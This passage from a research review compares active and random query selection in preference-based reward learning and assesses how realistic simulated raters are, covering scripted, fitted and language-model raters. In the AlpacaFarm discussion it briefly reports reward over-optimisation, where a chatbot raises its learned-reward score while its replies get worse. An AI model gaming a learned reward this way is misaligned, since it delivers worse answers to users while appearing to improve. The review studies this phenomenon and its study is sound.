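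They compared this method with two others. One asked questions when the car's estimate of how good its best action was had high uncertainty, and the other asked at random moments. Both offered a choice between the two actions the car currently rated highest.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at important points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
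| "Offered reasonable options" (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated from the step before | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Myers and colleagues' value-of-information method beat asking at random moments on every measure, and the differences in people's ratings were statistically significant. The random version chose only the timing of its questions at random and still picked the two most promising actions, so this is not quite a test of active against random questions. The method's advantage could come from better timing, better pairs of actions or both.

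The uncertainty method's results are a reason not to treat all active methods alike. More than four fifths of its questions repeated the previous question, much as an entropy score can keep selecting an evenly split question. People liked the resulting driving slightly better than that of the random version, but its speed was further from the one they preferred.

The third live study, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used a different form of answer. People watched a single clip of a robot arm picking up a spoon and told the robot what to improve, such as moving faster or staying further from a pan. The program converts the clip and the comment into points in a shared space, where adding the point for "move faster" to the point for a clip gives the position of a faster clip. It then treats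 the comment as a preference for this imagined clip over the one the person saw.

The program chooses the next clip by calculating the information gain over the comments a person might make. It assumes that the more directly a change leads from the clip a person saw to the one they would like best, the more likely they are to name it. Hirota and colleagues ran three user studies with ten people each. They report that active selection raised people's ratings by 8.3% on average compared with random selection, and that replacing comparisons with comments raised ratings by 23.9%. The two figures come from different comparisons, but they suggest that the kind of question can matter more than how the program chooses among questions of that kind.

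### User studies without random questions

The user studies by Christiano and colleagues, by Merker and colleagues, and in *Asking Easy Questions* had no random condition, so they cannot help settle whether active questions work better than random ones when real people answer.

The four conditions in Merker and colleagues' study varied two other things: whether the robot started with a corrected belief about the features that earlier teaching had covered badly, and whether it told people which of those features to focus on. After ten questions per task, both changes had significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier when the robot told them what to focus on, although some disliked judging one feature without weighing it against the others.

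Each participant answered 20 questions in each of four conditions, so adding a random condition would have increased their work by only a quarter. It would have shown whether the standard active learner, which served as the baseline, was any better than asking random questions. Merker and colleagues found large effects with twelve people, which suggests that a study of this size can detect a substantial gain.

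### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

Liu and colleagues' PRISM test, described in the previous section, belongs with the stored-label results. It is weaker evidence than the others because some of its answers may have been simulated.

| Study | Raters | Answers | What the learner fits | Active questions against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | 10, one at a time | Live | Smooth function of two features | Better |
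| Myers and colleagues | 22, one at a time | Live | Probabilities over prepared sets of preferences | Better, but random only in timing |
| Hirota and colleagues | 10 per study, one at a time | Live comments | Reward over learned features | Better |
| Zhou and Biyik | Crowd of about 100 | Stored | Neural network | No better |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,500 in 14 groups | Stored | Weighted sum of features | Slightly worse |

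In every study where active questions beat random ones, the learner questioned one person at a time and learned from the answers as they came in. In both tests where they did not, it learned from the stored answers of many people. Because the number of raters and the way answers were collected changed together, the table cannot show which matters. The size of the reward model is less likely to explain the difference on its own, because Liu and colleagues' simple model did not benefit from active questions either.

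The positive results may also overstate the benefit of active questions. Each of the three live studies tested a method that its own researchers had developed, with 10 to 22 people. Small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Zhou and Bıyık's negative result appears in an appendix to a paper whose main claims rest on synthetic labels. Erdem Bıyık co-authored four of the five studies, so they are not fully independent.

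Researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying one person's answers at a time. If active questions beat random ones in that replay, stored answers are not the problem, and the mixture of raters becomes the more likely explanation. The answers about kidney patients that Boerstler and colleagues collected would suit this test. A learner could choose 15 or 50 of one person's answers actively, choose the same number at random, and predict the rest from each set. The repeated pairs would also show how often each person contradicts themselves, and so how accurate even a perfect learner could be.

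## Simulated raters built to behave more like people

Studies with people are slow and small, so researchers will keep trying new query methods on simulated raters first. These early tests would be more useful if the simulated raters made the mistakes people make. Some researchers program particular errors into the rater, while others fit a model to answers people have already given. More recently, researchers have had language models answer in people's place.

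### Errors written into a program

The rater that Lee and colleagues wrote for B-Pref has become a template for later scripted raters. Given two segments, the program goes through four steps:

1. It adds up the reward in each segment. If both totals are below a threshold, it skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything like the desired behaviour.
2. If the totals differ by less than another threshold, it calls a tie, and the learner trains towards a 50/50 prediction.
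3. Otherwise, it draws a preference from a logistic formula that can give later moments more weight than earlier ones.
4. With a small probability ε, it reverses that preference, like a person who presses the wrong button.

The formula for drawing a preference is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,(r_t^A - r_t^B)\right)}$$

where H is the number of time steps in a segment, r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, every moment counts equally. At lower values the rater is short-sighted and judges a clip mostly by how it ends.

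Lee and colleagues' standard raters each change one setting of the perfect oracle. The noisy rater has β = 1, the short-sighted rater has γ = 0.9, and the careless rater reverses 10% of its answers. Because reward scales differ between tasks, the thresholds for skips and ties are each 10% of the reward that the current agent earns in an average segment.

Suppose two clips show a walking robot for 50 steps each. In clip A, the robot earns 0.6 points per step for 40 steps, then falls and earns nothing for the last 10. In clip B, it earns 0.4 points per step throughout. The returns are 24 and 20. If the current agent averages 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points per 50-step segment, so both thresholds are 2.5.

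| Rater | Answer |
|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | A |
| Skips poor pairs | A |
| Calls ties | A (a tie once the agent averages over 800 points) |
| Noisy, β = 1 | A, 98% of the time |
| Careless, ε = 0.1 | A, 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.9 | B |
| Noisy, careless and short-sighted | B, 80% of the time |

Only the short-sighted rater consistently picks the robot that stays on its feet, and only because the other robot falls at the end. With γ = 0.9, the last 10 of the 50 steps carry about 65% of the weight and the first 10 carry about 1%. If the other robot had fallen at the start and then got up, the fall would have had little effect on this rater's choice.

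The settings also interact, because discounting shrinks the totals. A short-sighted rater with β = 1 therefore makes many more random errors than a far-sighted one with the same β. If one clip earns 0.1 points more at every step, the returns differ by 5, and the far-sighted rater picks the worse clip 0.7% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the discounted difference is only about 1, and the error rate rises to 27%. A researcher would have to raise β to add short-sightedness without also adding random errors.

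### What the scripted errors did to learning

Lee and colleagues trained agents with PEBBLE and with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' system, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the raters that never give a wrong label (the perfect oracle and the ones that skip or call ties), but often did badly with the noisy and careless raters. Label smoothing, a common remedy that trains the learner towards 95% confidence in each answer instead of 100%, made little difference when they tried it with the careless rater.

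On hard tasks such as Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, ties or skips produced better agents than perfect labels did. This fits Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that ties helped their agents learn from people early in training. But B-Pref's rule for ties probably gets their timing wrong. Its simulated rater needs a bigger difference to state a preference as the agent improves, whereas people in Metcalf and colleagues' standing task declared fewer ties as training went on.

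The agents in this comparison of raters always chose questions by ensemble disagreement. Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions only on Quadruped, with PEBBLE. Ensemble disagreement and entropy did best, while choosing pairs that differed from one another did no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute. This is evidence that actively choosing questions can help with imperfect simulated raters, but they warn that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

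B-Pref's raters have three limits as stand-ins for people. Each standard rater makes only one kind of error, which helps to isolate its effect, but real people make several at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single rater matches a person, and suggest combining them. They also chose the error settings by hand instead of estimating them from human answers. Most importantly, every answer still comes from the benchmark's reward. Such a rater can misjudge how much reward a clip contains, but it cannot account for something the reward omits, as people did when they marked down a robot for lying on its back.

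### Crowds of scripted raters

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, extended the template to a population, creating 100 raters with random settings for each task. β was 1, 5 or infinite, the discount was between 0.8 and 1, and the chance of reversing an answer was up to 20%. Each question was equally likely to go to any rater. PEBBLE learned from these answers with and without the researchers' additions, which keep the predicted rewards in a narrow range and give more weight to the more confident reward models. The researchers aimed to restore the performance PEBBLE achieved with a perfect oracle.

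The population is less diverse than the title suggests. All 100 raters share one reward function, so they differ in reliability and short-sightedness but not in what they reward the robot for. Their threshold for a tie is at most 0.2 points, and a 50-step walking clip can earn up to 50, so they would call ties only between clips with almost identical returns. Xue and colleagues chose all their questions at random, so the study has no active learning condition.

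Another weakness of such populations is that the raters make random mistakes independently, so a majority vote removes most of them. People can also share a bias, which voting does not remove. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, simulates both kinds of error. In one version, each annotator has its own tendency towards certain labels when it errs, and in another, annotators share a bias. Preference-learning researchers could also give scripted raters a shared bias, for example by making most of a population overrate fast movement.

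### Later methods tested on scripted raters

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used B-Pref's raters to test *DUO*, a method named for the diverse, uncertain and on-policy questions it selects. The method favours clips that the current agent is likely to produce, since learning about behaviour the agent has abandoned does little to improve it. It discards pairs on which all its reward models predict the same winner, and scores the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. It then groups similar questions and asks one from each group. On Quadruped, it did better than nearly all of five earlier methods with each imperfect rater, but fell slightly behind one of them with the careless rater.

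Feng and colleagues also argue that entropy sampling, despite its good results with simulated raters, is unsuitable for people because it burdens them with hard pairs. Tests with most of B-Pref's simulated raters cannot show this problem, since those raters judge close pairs as accurately as other pairs and never get tired.

Their own test with a person had only one user, who already knew the task. The user answered 150 questions from *DUO* and 150 from PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with *DUO* succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. The result is encouraging for *DUO*, but the test does not measure an active gain, because the user answered no randomly chosen questions.

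In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) have the rater name the behaviour in a clip, such as running or jumping, instead of comparing two clips. They argue that people sort behaviour into everyday categories with little effort. But they simulated the feedback, as earlier studies had done, to make the experiments easier to run and reproduce. Simulated feedback can show how much the learner gains from such labels, but not whether people find them easy to give.

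Researchers also use the word "realistic" for quite modest changes. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) uses it for tests with a noisy, probabilistic simulated oracle. Random noise is more realistic than perfect answers, but realism also depends on which questions receive the noise. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) models this more carefully. In its model, people answer most reliably when a pair balances similarity and distinctness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational rater's accuracy depends only on the gap in reward. However, the paper's query method is designed for this model, so testing it on users who follow the model would again be a matched simulation.

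### Raters fitted to people's answers

Researchers who have a record of human answers can estimate the errors from it instead of choosing them by hand. The simplest approach is to keep a formula and fit its parameters, such as β or the discount, to the record. They can also train a neural network to predict the probability of each answer directly from the question. Some models also have separate parameters for each annotator, so the simulation can include people who answer differently.

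Researchers can also change the formula itself. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that learn by asking people to rank several items or pick out the best example. It models the answers using a relationship, observed in experiments, between how people score an item and the item's distance from the classifier's boundary. The learner uses this model to choose its questions. In a word-sentiment task, it cut learning time by more than 57% compared with an active learner that could only ask for labels. Because the baseline was also active, this figure measures the value of richer questions, not of active selection.

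Even if the simulated rater uses a formula fitted to people, the problem of matched simulation remains when the learner is given the same formula, because the learner still has an exact model of the rater's errors. Experimenters could avoid this by fitting a flexible rater to human data and leaving the learner with its usual, simpler assumptions.

*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) uses an elaborate simulated user. One part of the model predicts which set of images a user will select, and another predicts how satisfied the user will be with the images on offer. The model also includes types of user with different tastes. The researchers generated more than 30,000 sessions of five turns each and added them to data from human raters, which made the image system's training more robust. This use differs from comparing query methods, because a simulated user can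 provide helpful training data even if it would rank two learning methods in the wrong order.

### How well fitted raters predict new answers

*PEARL* (2026), a study of AI tutors, reports how a learned reward model's accuracy varies with the difficulty of the question. Two experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues independently, then resolved their disagreements. The model agreed with their final judgments on 82% of all pairs, 69% of the closest pairs and 94% of the clearest. If it stood in for the teachers in a test of entropy sampling, the 82% average would overstate its accuracy, because the learner would mostly ask about pairs like the closest ones. Whether 69% is a poor result depends on how often the two teachers initially agreed with each other on those pairs.

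An accurate simulated rater should also be uncertain where people are divided. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two small language models to predict what share of people would give each answer, using thousands of items that several people had labelled. The table shows the better model's results on random samples of 1,000 items. The F1 score measures how well the model predicts the majority answer, and 1 is perfect. The correlation measures how well its predicted disagreement matches the real disagreement from item to item.

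| What people judged | Majority answer (F1) | Disagreement (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.63 | 0.29 |

On chatbot preferences, the task closest to reward learning, the fitted model could barely predict where people would disagree. Each item had only a few annotators, so the measured disagreement is imprecise, which lowers all the correlations. But larger language models did better on the same data, so some of the disagreement must be predictable. The fitted model's failure suggests that a set of human answers can be too small or too noisy to fit a realistic rater, even when it contains thousands of items.

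There is less evidence on how well a fitted rater predicts people who were not in the record. Boerstler and colleagues found that even one person's answers vary from day to day, and a new person's answers would usually differ more than that.

People's answers also depend on the circumstances in which they give them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training can change which formula fits people's answers, so a simulated rater fitted to untrained volunteers may be a poor substitute for the instructed workers a project will employ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, lists wording, the choice of labels, the order of presentation and the interface among the neglected causes of disagreement. It also found that when models explain an annotator's answers, the explanations are usually not checked against the annotator's behaviour.

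### Language models as raters

A language model can answer questions about new clips or texts without anyone first writing a reward function. This avoids the main limit of B-Pref's raters, because the model's answers can reflect anything it has learned about human judgement.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, an influential early system of this kind for training chatbots. They first had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies using a single prompt. It agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But its answers varied less than people's, and methods developed with it could behave differently than they did with people. For example, it gave a misleading picture of over-optimisation, in which a chatbot keeps scoring higher on the learned reward model while its replies get worse.

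Dubois and colleagues therefore replaced the single rater with 13 that used different models, prompt formats and examples. They also reversed 25% of the answers at random. A thousand simulated answers cost about $6, roughly a fiftieth of the price of human answers.

The random reversals make the rater agree with people less often. If a rater agrees with people 65% of the time, reversing a quarter of its answers at random lowers its agreement to about 58%. Dubois and colleagues accepted this because they wanted learning methods to behave in the simulation as they do with people, and the noise improved the simulation in that respect.

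This kind of noise is less suitable for testing active learning because it affects clear and close pairs alike. The 13 raters probably disagree more on close pairs than on clear ones, as people do, but the added noise reduces that difference.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PrefCLM*, applied a crowd of language models to robots. Each model writes a short program that scores a whole clip, so the score can reflect qualities like smoothness that adding up scores for separate moments would miss. Another program then combines the scores into a single answer. On standard tasks, robots trained with these answers did about as well as, or better than, robots trained with scripted raters designed by experts. In a study with ten people, the language models also revised their scoring programs in response to comments, which made people more satisfied with the robot.

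Combining the scores removes much of the uncertainty that a simulation of people would need to keep. Each scoring program divides its belief among the first clip, the second clip and "undecided". Suppose a program scores two clips 6 and 4, and can assign at most half of its belief to "undecided". Wang and colleagues' formula then assigns 0.36 to the first clip, 0.24 to the second and 0.40 to "undecided", so the program's result on its own would be a tie. Combining two identical programs changes the figures to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, and the result is a preference for the first clip. This may well be a good way to train a robot, but the combined rater is more decisive than any of its members, whereas an individual person would often hesitate over a close pair.

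### Do language models disagree where people do?

Ni and colleagues compared 60 ways of using language models to predict human disagreement, with models ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On chatbot preferences, the best setup's predictions had a correlation of 0.23 with the real disagreement. That is much higher than the small fitted models achieved, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between items. The best setup predicted the majority answer much better, with an F1 score of 0.74.

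They also tested pairs on which people were sharply divided, with a third to a half of the annotators in the minority. On these pairs, the best language-model setup for chatbot preferences was off by 0.18 on average when predicting the share of people who chose each reply. Always predicting an even split would have been more accurate, because its error could be at most 0.17.

How the model was asked made a large difference. Researchers can ask a language model the same question ten times and count the answers, or ask it once to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer. Counting was usually better for predicting the majority answer, but in more than nine out of ten comparisons, asking for percentages predicted disagreement better. A simulated rater that uses the model's own answer may therefore be too consistent. A designer could instead ask for the percentages and draw each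 answer at random with those probabilities.

Models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the most divisive items. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples where the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. But asking a chat model to think step by step improved its predictions, so the worse results may come more from the training than from the reasoning.

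These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. But larger models in the study improved more at predicting the majority answer than at predicting disagreement, so greater general ability may not be enough.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports more favourable results from comparing 13 language models with trained human coders who classified texts according to written rules. The more capable models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Disagreements were also concentrated in the same texts, which suggests that the models and the people found similar cases difficult. A simulated rater for active learning needs this property, because active methods tend to seek out difficult cases.

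The two studies probably differ because their raters were judging different things. Written rules give coders a shared standard, so they disagree mainly where a text or a rule is ambiguous. People who compare chatbot replies can also disagree because they want different things, which is harder to infer from the text. Judging clips of robots may fall in between, depending on how detailed the instructions are.

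### Why agreement is a poor measure of realism

Agreement with people's answers is the easiest property of a simulated rater to measure, but a rater can score well on it by behaving less like a person. The table compares three simulated raters with a hypothetical person who answers with β = 7, using the earlier pool with equal numbers of pairs whose returns differ by 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

| Simulated rater | Agreement with the person | Errors on the closest pairs |
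|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 88% | 0% |
| Exact copy of the person, β = 7 | 83% | 33% |
| Reverses 12% of answers, whatever the pair | 79% | 12% |

The perfect oracle agrees with the person most often because the exact copy makes its own random mistakes, often on different questions from the person's. A researcher selecting raters by agreement would therefore choose the oracle and leave out the errors that an active learner is most likely to encounter.

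Researchers who simulate users of search engines and chatbots have thought about this problem for longer. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) ultimately judges a simulator by how well it predicts a system's performance with real users. A simulator used to compare systems should therefore be judged mainly by whether it helps researchers find the best one. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun et al., 2022) separately tests whether a simulated user's replies resemble human ones and whether the simulated user can distinguish better dialogue systems from worse ones.

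How closely a simulated user resembles real people is only loosely related to how accurately it ranks systems. *SimEval-IR* (2026) measured how closely simulated search users resembled real ones, for example in how far down a page of results they clicked, and how well each simulated user ranked ten search systems. Across two collections of searches, the correlations between realism and ranking accuracy were between 0.22 and 0.43 in absolute value, so even the best measure of realism explained less than a fifth of the variation in ranking accuracy. The link was stronger in one collection, where correlations reached 0.75.

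Simulated users are also least reliable when two systems are nearly equal. *AutoSim* (2026) compares a language-model user's rankings of search systems with those of official assessors. The rankings agreed well when the systems clearly differed in quality. But among the six most closely matched systems, the simulated user put about five of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on one year's data, and about one on the next year's. Giving the simulated user a personality did not improve its rankings. Similar errors could affect tests of active learning, where an active method and its random counterpart are often nearly equal.

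### A test suited to active learning

A simulated rater is realistic enough for comparing active and random questions if it leads researchers to the same conclusion as people would. To test this, researchers need several learners, each with an active and a random version, and a pool of questions that people have answered. They could tune the simulated rater on some people's answers, then run every learner twice, once with the simulated rater and once with the remaining people's answers. Both runs should use the same measure of success, such as accuracy in predicting held-out human answers, so that a difference in scoring is not mistaken for a difference between raters.

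The test should compare each learner's active gain as well as the overall ranking. Suppose there are five learners, each with an active and a random version that are next to each other in the ranking. A simulated rater could put the two versions in the wrong order for every learner and still score 0.94 on the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The high score would hide its errors on the comparison that matters here, between active and random versions of the same learner.

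Results will also vary between groups of people. Researchers could split the human raters in half and see how closely the two halves agree on each learner's gain. If a simulated rater predicts the gain about as well as one half predicts the other, it is as good as the data can show. Researchers should also record how many errors and ties each set of questions produces, since a simulated rater could get the gain right for the wrong reason.

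No study has run this test to validate a simulated rater. Dubois and colleagues ran a similar one. They defined success as getting the same ranking of methods in simulation as with people, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. The correlation fell to 0.94 when they left out chatbots they had not trained themselves, whose scores could differ between simulation and people only because the judges differed. But the methods all learned from the same fixed set of comparisons, so none chose its own questions.

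Zhou and Biyik came closest to this subject, although they tested learners rather than raters. With their simulated rater, three of five learners showed gains that did not appear with the crowd's labels. They had not tuned that rater to the crowd, so the result is evidence against one standard rater but not against simulation in general.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with PRISM allow a rougher check of the simulation. The same strategy came first of four in both, but choosing only the questions came second in the simulation and last on PRISM. This is weak evidence either way, because the two experiments used different tasks and some of the PRISM answers may have been simulated.

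One addition would make Zhou and Biyik's experiment a proper test of simulated raters that behave more like people. Researchers could fit a simulated rater to half of the crowd's answers, including the ties and the errors on close pairs, and run the same ten versions with it. If the active versions gained nothing with this rater either, it would have reproduced the result with people, which the standard simulated rater did not.
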